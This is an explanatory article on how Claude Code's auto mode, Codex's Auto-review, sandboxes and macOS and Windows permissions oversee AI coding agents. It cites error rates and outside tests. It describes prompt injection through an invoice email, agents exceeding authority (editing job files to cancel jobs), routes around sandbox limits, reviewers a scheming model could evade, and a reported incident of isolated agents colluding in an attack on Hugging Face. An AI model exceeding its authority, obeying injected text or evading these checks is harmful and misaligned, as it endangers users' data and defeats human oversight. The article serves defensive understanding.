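When the agent produces a tool call, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, except for very broad allow rules, which auto mode ignores. If no rule decides the call, read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead, except for edits to certain protected files. Anthropic exempts ordinary edits from the classifier because checking them would slow down routine coding, and because users can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of files.

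Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP servers. In the invoice task, the classifier would review `write_cell` unless the user had already allowed it. An MCP server's author can mark a tool as needing an answer from the user, and the prompt then appears even in auto mode.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. If it does, it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer decides whether the call runs. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

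The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off security logs.

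Users can change what the classifier allows by giving instructions in the conversation. According to Anthropic's guide, if the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code even where the default rules would allow them. But the host doesn't store this as a rule, so the limit can disappear when it summarises a long session. Permission has to be more specific than a prohibition. For example, "You can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch whose history the agent may overwrite.

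After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

An unattended run may have nobody to ask for approval. In the original design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now the action stays blocked, but the agent keeps working.

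### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the prose, as it does the command descriptions, because the agent could use it to claim, for example, that the user approved something earlier. It removes the results because they can bring a stranger's text into the conversation.

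Suppose the invoice email contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's bank letters to the sender. The classifier receives the request to enter an invoice total and then a call that sends bank letters to a stranger, but not the email. It can still detect that the call doesn't match the request.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent misreads a total of 418.60 and tries to enter 481.60, the classifier can't detect the error, because the correct number is in a tool result that the classifier doesn't see. Similarly, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

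Anthropic also tested giving the classifier different inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This design partly solves the problem with commands such as `python total.py`. If the agent wrote `total.py` during the session, the program's text is in an earlier tool call, and the classifier can judge it. If the file was already in the project, the classifier may have only the command to judge.

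Anthropic has since added some information back. The classifier now receives the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, so both it and the agent have the project's written rules. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

A separate probe scans tool results for signs of prompt injection before the agent receives them. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's input. The injected text still reaches the agent, so the probe gives weaker protection than blocking the text would. To do harm, an injection would have to influence the agent despite any warning and then lead it to make a tool call that the classifier classifies as harmless and in line with the user's request.

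Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents. The classifier checks the instructions when the main agent hands over the work, because the second agent would otherwise treat them as the user's own. The classifier then checks each of the second agent's actions and reviews the finished work. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the second agent's report, with a warning at the top.

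### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions when it introduced the design.

| Test set | What counts as an error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocking a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised | Letting the action run | 6.6% | 17% |
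| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Letting the action run | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this because a classifier that blocked one harmless call in twelve would be tiresome to use.

The 0.4% is the share of harmless calls that auto mode blocks. It doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the classifier lets through. If each harmless call has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 100 such calls has a 33% chance of at least one needless block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). A session with 1,000 would average four needless blocks and have a 98% chance of at least one. Each block usually leads only to a retry, since the agent can look for another route.

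If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of it needlessly blocking any given three calls in a row would be about one in 16 million. In practice the errors probably cluster, because an agent that needs a company server the classifier doesn't recognise will be blocked repeatedly. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

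The misses matter more for safety. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Of 10,000 calls, ten would be dangerous, and the classifier, which misses 17% of dangerous calls, would stop about eight and let about two run. It would also block about 40 harmless calls, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. A user who gets used to mistaken blocks might start approving blocked actions without reading them, as people already do with approval prompts.

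The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine misses among 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. When one user said "Clean up the PR", for instance, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. The company calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human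 review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

An outside test in spring 2026 also examined consent. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of system maintenance, such as cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster. In each case, there were wrong targets similar to the right one. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another person also had a job for that ticket. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

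| Actions | Unauthorised actions that ran | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits made up 36.8% of the actions. The test environments kept their records in files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it often edited the records directly. It did this to cancel the job, not to avoid the classifier. Auto mode let these edits through because it treats edits in the project folder as routine.

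Overall, auto mode made little difference. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks. Auto mode helped most with restarting services, where the safe completion rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their requests ambiguous. The share of file edits also depends on their test environments, since a real cluster rarely stores its job list in a file the agent can edit. They also relied on another model to label the actions, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

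The classifier has changed since April, but the exemption for file edits remains. In the invoice task, if the user keeps the accounts as a plain text table in the project folder, the agent could overwrite last month's total without review. The user could undo this if the folder is under version control and they notice the change.

### The tests behind the new default

Anthropic published more evidence in August, when it changed the default. Besides the study with 1,053 testers, it reported an outside test of the classifier, an analysis of real sessions and a test of prompt injection.

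Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

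Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the changes work in general. The 7% applies to these attacks and isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

The analysis of real sessions covered May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. The analysis looked for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. Such harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

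This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and some choose manual review because the work is risky. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes switching from auto mode to checking each call by hand when a session touches live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will have more opportunities for serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode's sessions were flagged.

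Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test prompt injection, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models in `bypassPermissions` mode | 0.09% on average |
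| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The zero is good for users, but it is weak evidence that the classifier works. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks themselves and auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. For Codex, the figures correspond to 137 successes with Full Access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Some of this reduction may be due to the sandbox, which Full Access removes.

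Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But these attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios. If repeats of the same scenario usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 72 independent attempts, which would be compatible with a rate of up to about 4%.

The comparison between companies has other limits, most of which Anthropic states. The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. All the models used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at "high". Trajectory Labs used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly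 before Anthropic published the results. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection in coding agents, would like "more independent confirmation".

Auto mode has nevertheless spread quickly. It is now also the default for companies that use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps for individual and team plans. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law, and for unattended runs where nobody has chosen a mode.

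Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Some users keep a few decisions for themselves. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages or emails to other people. That restriction would also suit the invoice task.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex requires review only for calls that would leave the sandbox. Within the sandbox, its agent can normally read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands with no network access. In manual approval mode, the user decides whether the agent may go beyond these limits. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides.

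*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

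The reviewer receives more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to look up information. In the invoice task, it could compare the number in a call with the total in the email. But it would also receive any instructions a stranger had put in that email, and the agent's own account of why the action was safe.

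| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Read-only actions and most edits in the project folder | Actions that the sandbox and approval settings already allow |
| Does the reviewer receive tool results? | No | Yes |
| Does it receive the agent's prose? | No | Yes |
| What happens after repeated refusals? | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

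In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer had rated most of the additional misses as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each company built its own test cases.

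The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This figure measures convenience more than safety, since users approve nearly everything.

A call to an MCP server goes to the reviewer only if the tool's annotations or the approval settings require approval. A tool falsely labelled as read-only might therefore avoid review unless the user or the company has set a stricter rule. Requests to use an app through computer use still go to the user. If the user disagrees with a refusal, they can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

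OpenAI says that Auto-review isn't a guarantee. Human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The company also warns that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

Auto-review has changed considerably since those results. In April it used GPT-5.4 Thinking. By June it ran on a specialised model, although the user was still the default reviewer, according to *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI introduced safer review settings for models with strong hacking abilities (Vaughan, 2026, *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*). Two days later, it added a command-line option that turns on Auto-review without editing a settings file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex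 CLI v0.147.0*). Version 0.170.0, listed on 18 November, changed the reviewer's code further (Releasebot, 2026, *Codex Updates & Release Notes*). Trajectory Labs tested version 0.144.5, so its Codex figures may no longer apply.

### Running the command first

Both reviewers usually have to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proposes running the command first and judging the result. Its example is `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. Depending on a project file called the Makefile, the command might delete only the temporary files or the source code as well.

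Their system, Caper, handles each shell command in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with no network access, records what the command does, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It gives a second model a short report of the effects, such as changed files, reads of password files and attempts to connect to the internet. The model compares these with the user's request.
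4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. They ran Claude Code twice, once with auto mode and once with Caper in place of auto mode's classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Caper also blocked fewer of the harmless versions, 2.0% compared with 3.9%.

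On a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers, the difference was much smaller, with harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 10.0% under Caper. The harm in these tasks wasn't always hidden inside a tool, so knowing the effects helped less. Auto mode also ran without Anthropic's models in these tests, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as both approvers. The results therefore compare the two designs and don't measure the auto mode that Claude Code users have.

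A further experiment, with Caper running outside Claude Code, shows why the report helps. Without the report, Caper's approver allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With it, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When the model had to predict the effects from the command and the files named in it, it allowed harm in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A model can prevent damage by refusing whatever it is unsure about, but a user would soon switch it off for blocking so much harmless work.

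It also matters who judges the effects. Zhong and colleagues proposed a filesystem that shows an agent its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. In the same 102 tasks, 35.3% of runs with that system ended in harm. The agent undid changes in 66 runs, and 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing ended in harm. In the full design, the user can reject the changes at the end, but that returns the decision to a person.

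Caper adds little delay. The approver typically takes 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox adds around half a second to a command that goes ahead.

Caper's limits are more serious. It observes only one run, and a program could behave differently the next time or when it detects a sandbox. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it cuts off the network, and commands that need the internet may fail there.

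For the invoice task, Caper could check a script that adds up a year of totals and saves them in a local file. It couldn't test `send_mail`, because a test run would send the email. Caper also covers only shell commands, so a call to the mail server would go through the host's ordinary checks. Those checks can examine the recipient and the text, but not what the server does with them.

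## What do the operating system and the sandbox enforce?

The operating system can restrict what a server or a command does after the host has let it run. It can refuse to open a file or make a connection even if the model requested the action, the classifier approved it and the user clicked "Yes". A host can set such restrictions by starting a program in a sandbox, and a user can set others by granting or refusing an application's operating-system permissions.

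### Sandboxes for shell commands

An allow rule for Python lets any Python program run, but a process sandbox can still restrict what that program does. If `total.py` is supposed to add up a year of invoices but tries to delete photos in another folder, the operating system blocks the deletion, whether the model made a mistake or followed instructions in a stranger's email. Anthropic notes that the restrictions also cover any scripts and programs the command starts.

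On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a program a limited view of the computer's files and network. On Linux, Codex also uses seccomp, which restricts the requests a program can make to the core of the operating system.

In both products, a sandboxed command can normally write to the project folder and temporary folders, but to little else. Some files in the project folder are also read-only. In Claude Code, these include its settings and the folders for skills and hooks, because a command that could edit them might grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection for Codex's settings and the `.git` folder, which holds a project's version history.

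Reading is less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys. The user can block access to particular files, or to everything outside the working folders. Without such a block, the main protection for private files is that the command can't easily send them anywhere.

A command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested server against a list of allowed servers, which starts empty. When a command needs a new server, the host asks the user. In auto mode, the model instead names the server in advance, and the approval classifier reviews it with the command.

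Anthropic argues that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a compromised agent could send out the user's private keys. Without the file limit, it could gain network access by tampering with the system.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Network access at the start | None until someone approves a server | Off |
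| What happens when a command needs more? | The host asks about the server, or the model requests a retry outside the sandbox | The host asks for approval |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | Codex's own Windows sandbox |

Once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. A command can then change files in the project folder without the user's approval, even in Manual mode, where the host's own editing tool would have prompted the user first. The sandbox also doesn't check whether a permitted change is correct, so `total.py` can replace every total with zero if the accounts are in the project folder.

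### When a task needs wider access

Some common tools, including Docker, which runs programs in containers, don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database software can't connect to its server, and on a Mac a command can't open a file in another application. To use these tools, someone has to loosen the sandbox's limits, and a small change can remove most of the protection.

If a command fails in the sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it. In Manual mode, the user then gets a prompt that labels the command "unsandboxed", but an existing allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. For example, if `Bash(python *)` is saved as an allow rule, a Python program that the sandbox has just stopped can run again with the user's full access and no prompt. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the retry needs no approval, and connections to unlisted servers normally go through as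 well. The operating system therefore enforces the sandbox only for commands that the host runs inside it.

Users can close these gaps with two settings. One makes Claude Code ignore requests to leave the sandbox, and the other stops it from starting if the sandbox isn't available. Without the second setting, commands on Linux run with no sandbox if a component is missing.

A user can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against listing an interpreter such as Python, or a script in the project folder, because the model could write the code and then run it with full access. The host's permission rules still apply to these commands. A project's settings file can also list exceptions, so a person who downloads somebody else's project may get its exceptions too. Claude Code ignores a project's exceptions if an administrator has turned off retries outside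 the sandbox, or if the user has done so with a startup option.

Users can make a similar mistake with Codex's network settings. Turning on network access for commands gives them unrestricted connections unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature and lists the permitted servers. OpenAI doesn't use the unrestricted setting for its own work. It says its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

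Users can usually make narrower exceptions to the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that combine file and network rules for a task, such as one that lets Codex inspect a project without editing it. If a single command needs more access, OpenAI suggests a rule for that command instead of wider access for everything. Anthropic advises first allowing access to one more folder or server before taking a tool out of the sandbox.

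Claude Code can also hide a password or access key from a command that needs to use it. The command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key only when the request goes to a permitted server. If the agent follows an injected instruction to print the key, it prints the placeholder instead. To make the replacement, the proxy must decrypt the command's traffic, which is an experimental feature. On a Mac, this protection works for keys in environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) but not for keys in files.

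### What stays outside the sandbox

In the invoice task, Claude Code's sandbox would cover `total.py` but not `write_cell`. Local MCP servers and the commands in hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so a plugin's author can supply code that the sandbox doesn't restrict. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files also run outside it and follow the host's permission rules instead. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the built-in Read tool may still be able to read it.

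Computer use is also outside the sandbox, so an agent whose shell commands can't reach the network can still send an email by clicking in an approved mail program.

A user who wants one boundary around the host, its servers and its hooks has to run the whole host inside it. Anthropic offers a program that wraps all of Claude Code in the same kind of sandbox, and also suggests containers. According to Willison's summary of how Anthropic contains its products, Cowork goes further and uses a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. But Cowork's computer use happens on the real desktop, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what Claude does there.

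### What the Mac's permissions cover

On a Mac, a program must also satisfy Apple's privacy rules, known as TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control). These are separate from ordinary file permissions, which determine what each user account can open. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that the privacy rules apply to each app and protect places such as the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. An app may therefore need consent to read a file even if the user who started the app owns the file.

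Three of these permissions matter most for agents.

| Permission | What the application can do | What the invoice task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screen Recording | Record the screen and the computer's sound | Pictures of two programs |
| Accessibility | Read other programs' windows and operate them | Clicks and typing in those two programs |
| Full Disk Access | Open protected files across the disk, including mail, messages and browsing history | One workbook |

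The permissions are much broader than the task requires. A computer-use module requests Screen Recording permission to take screenshots, but the macOS prompt quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) also mentions system audio and "personal or sensitive information that may be visible or audible". macOS periodically reminds users of this permission, but since version 15.1 it has done so less often for apps they use regularly. Someone who uses an agent every day would therefore probably see fewer reminders.

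Apple requires consent for Accessibility partly so that apps can't use it to get around other protections. An app that can't open the mail files might otherwise operate the mail program and read the messages on the screen. Full Disk Access gives the broadest file access of the three, but it doesn't override ordinary file permissions, so an app still can't open files that the user's account can't.

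macOS gives these permissions to an application and has no separate entry for a model. When an app starts a command, macOS looks for the app responsible for it, through what The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) calls the attribution chain. A command has no window in which to ask for consent, so it depends on its parent app. If someone runs the command from Terminal, the parent is Terminal.

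Many people give Terminal Full Disk Access so that their own commands work without interruption. If they later run Claude Code in Terminal, commands that the model requests can have the same access. Claude Code's sandbox can restrict those commands, but it is off by default, and even when it is on, it lets them read most of the disk.

macOS also treats some actions as consent. If a user picks a file in an app's Open dialog, the app can normally edit that file without a further question, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). This is sensible when a person holds the mouse. An agent that operates the spreadsheet program through computer use can presumably pick a file in the same dialog, and the choice then reflects the model's output, whatever the user intended.

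None of these permissions restricts a remote server. If the agent reads the invoice through a mail connector that logs in over the internet, it never opens the Mac's mail files, so refusing Full Disk Access doesn't limit what the connector can read.

### Muse and Full Disk Access

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant, by requiring "very explicit user action". It said the permission existed so that backup apps could work, but that some developers were using it in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. Apple added that the risks would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous.

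Apple's statement didn't name any product, but Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) connects it to complaints about Muse, an agent from Meta. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc, had accused Muse of reading private messages on his Mac and said he had not enabled Full Disk Access. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that Muse could access messages only if the user enabled both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector, and that the user could withdraw access at any time.

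*Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports that Aten said he had refused the Messages connector but later found it enabled. A follow-up article by Aten implies that he turned Full Disk Access on, then off, and that Muse could still read messages afterwards. If that happened, macOS may have a security fault. Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Heer finds Aten's description too unclear to settle the matter, which seems right on this evidence.

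Even if Meta's account is correct, macOS enforces only one of the two conditions, Full Disk Access. The other, the Messages connector, is a setting in Meta's own software. Once a user grants Full Disk Access, macOS no longer blocks the app from reading the messages, and the user has to trust that Meta's software reads them only when the connector is on.

Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, suggests that people may grant so much access without realising it because many expect a Mac to protect them as an iPhone does. An iPhone app can't read a user's email or iMessages even if the user agrees to every request it makes, whereas agreeing to every request on a Mac gives access to almost the whole disk. Gruber offers this as a likely explanation and has no figures for how many users have complained.

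### The new controls in macOS 27.3

In the second test version of macOS 27.3, released in November, Apple split a broad setting for controlling the device into two, called Accessibility and System & App Protection Override (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). Users can require an app to ask each time it needs access. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app uses the override to control another.

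The most useful change for agents is that users can grant narrower access. According to Apple's support document, quoted in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026), for some apps the user can choose particular protected folders, or particular apps for an agent to control. For the invoice task, a user could allow one folder of accounts and the spreadsheet program. Claude Code and Codex already prompt the user for permission to use individual apps, but the hosts' own code runs those checks. With the new grant, macOS could refuse access to other apps even if the host's check failed.

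A user can still choose the full override. Apple warns that an app with this permission can control the whole Mac, access all of the user's data, see background windows and capture every keystroke. The warning is much clearer about the consequences than the name "Accessibility" was, but a user who approves prompts by habit could approve this one too.

The change covers only new requests, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it. Developers also have to support the smaller grants, which Viticci notes is up to companies such as Meta and OpenAI. Several early testers reported that they couldn't dismiss the menu bar indicator, and one found it annoying for apps that already had permission, such as window managers. People may stop noticing an indicator that is visible most of the time.

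Apple's own assistant, Siri, doesn't go through the same process. Viticci points out that it has comparable access but doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer worries that strict limits on other companies' agents would leave them unable to compete with Siri, though he doubts this is Apple's motive. The smaller grants partly address his concern because other agents can still get access, but Apple decides how alarming the request looks.

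macOS 27.3 was still in testing as of early December. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reports that the newest test version includes Private Folders, a feature that lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access.

### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft has tried a different design, in which an agent gets its own user account. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent can open programs while the user continues to work. The agent can see little of the user's desktop. Microsoft considers the workspace more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks.

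Because the agent has its own account, Windows can apply ordinary file permissions to it. The account starts with limited access to the user's personal folders. If an agent needs a file from Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures or Videos, Windows prompts the user to choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for that agent. One choice covers all six folders, so a user who gives an agent access to an invoice in Downloads also gives it access to any tax returns in Documents. macOS 27.3 allows a finer choice than Windows does.

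The account can also access folders open to every user of the computer and, by default, programs installed for everyone. To keep an agent away from such a program, someone has to install it only for particular users.

Windows also has a list of extensions, the On-Device Registry, where developers can register agent connectors. These are MCP servers that give agents access to Windows programs and system tools. A spreadsheet server on this list would run inside the agent workspace by default, and Windows would ask the user before letting an agent run it. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, has an important gap because it leaves local MCP servers with the user's full access. Developers can presumably still distribute a server without registering it, and these protections would then depend on the host.

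Microsoft documents the account, the workspace and the folder choices as working features. It also lists design goals that go beyond them. Agents should produce logs, and Windows should be able to verify those logs against a record that reveals tampering. Users should be able to approve an agent's plan and watch its progress. An agent should never have more authority than the user who started it.

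Microsoft began offering the workspace to Windows Insiders, people who test early versions of Windows, in November 2025, and added the containment of connectors that December. At that point the whole feature was experimental and off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and only for everyone who used the computer. Microsoft planned to add more detailed controls before a general release.

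### Can the operating system tell the agent from the user?

macOS can often tell which app is acting, but not whether a person or a model chose the action. If the agent runs a command in Terminal and the user then types the same command there, the privacy rules treat both as Terminal's. Claude Code can tell them apart and usually sandboxes only the model's commands. macOS then enforces different limits on the two, but it relies on the host to say which is which.

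The on-screen indicator in macOS 27.3 can show that ChatGPT is controlling the spreadsheet program, but after the click, the spreadsheet program uses its own access to change the file. Someone who later finds the wrong total in C14 could learn from the file that the spreadsheet program saved it, but probably not whether the user or the agent entered the number.

Windows is better at separating an agent's actions from the user's when the agent stays in its workspace, because the agent's programs run under a separate account. Microsoft's stated aim is for all of an agent's actions to be "distinguishable from those taken by a user". A known fault in the preview illustrates the separation, since Windows could warn that someone else was still using the computer when a user tried to shut it down during an agent's task.

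The separation doesn't cover agents that work elsewhere. Codex's computer use on Windows takes over the active desktop, so its clicks presumably reach programs running under the user's own account. An agent that logs in to a website or mail service as the user also looks like the user there, whatever account it has on the computer.

A separate account also identifies only the agent. If an invoice email causes the agent to try to delete a folder, Windows can block the deletion if the agent lacks access, and it can record which agent made the attempt. It can't determine whether the instruction came from the user or the email. The account limits the damage a confused deputy can do and makes that damage easier to investigate, but the agent can still misuse the access it has.

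### When isolation fails

Anthropic describes its sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". The proxy normally checks only the name of a server, not the contents of an encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might sometimes reach servers that aren't on the list. If the user allows a large site where anyone can store files, such as GitHub, a command may be able to send private data there. Users can also weaken the sandbox by letting a command write to the wrong folder or contact a powerful service on the same computer.

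A far larger failure occurred in July 2026, in OpenAI's own test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked partly at OpenAI's offices and could examine the agents' messages and reasoning. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material and lacked data on a small part of the activity.

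The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and an agent entering an invoice total has much less reason to look for a way around its limits. The incident also didn't involve the sandboxes in Claude Code or Codex on an ordinary computer. But the isolation failed even though OpenAI had expert staff and full control of the environment. A user with a default installation has less reason to assume that a boundary holds just because a settings page shows it as on.

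For a simple check, Anthropic's guide suggests asking Claude to run a few commands that the sandbox should block, such as one that creates a file outside the permitted folders. Claude has to run them, because commands that the user types at Claude Code's prompt usually run outside the sandbox and would succeed whether or not it was working. This check can reveal that the sandbox never started, but it doesn't test whether the sandbox would contain an agent that is trying to escape.

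What is inside the boundary also matters. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access within a container, a malicious project could still send out anything the container holds, including Codex's own login. For the invoice task, a container with only the March invoice and a copy of the spreadsheet would leave much less to steal than one connected to the user's whole Documents folder.

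## What can the extension itself do to the model and the machine?

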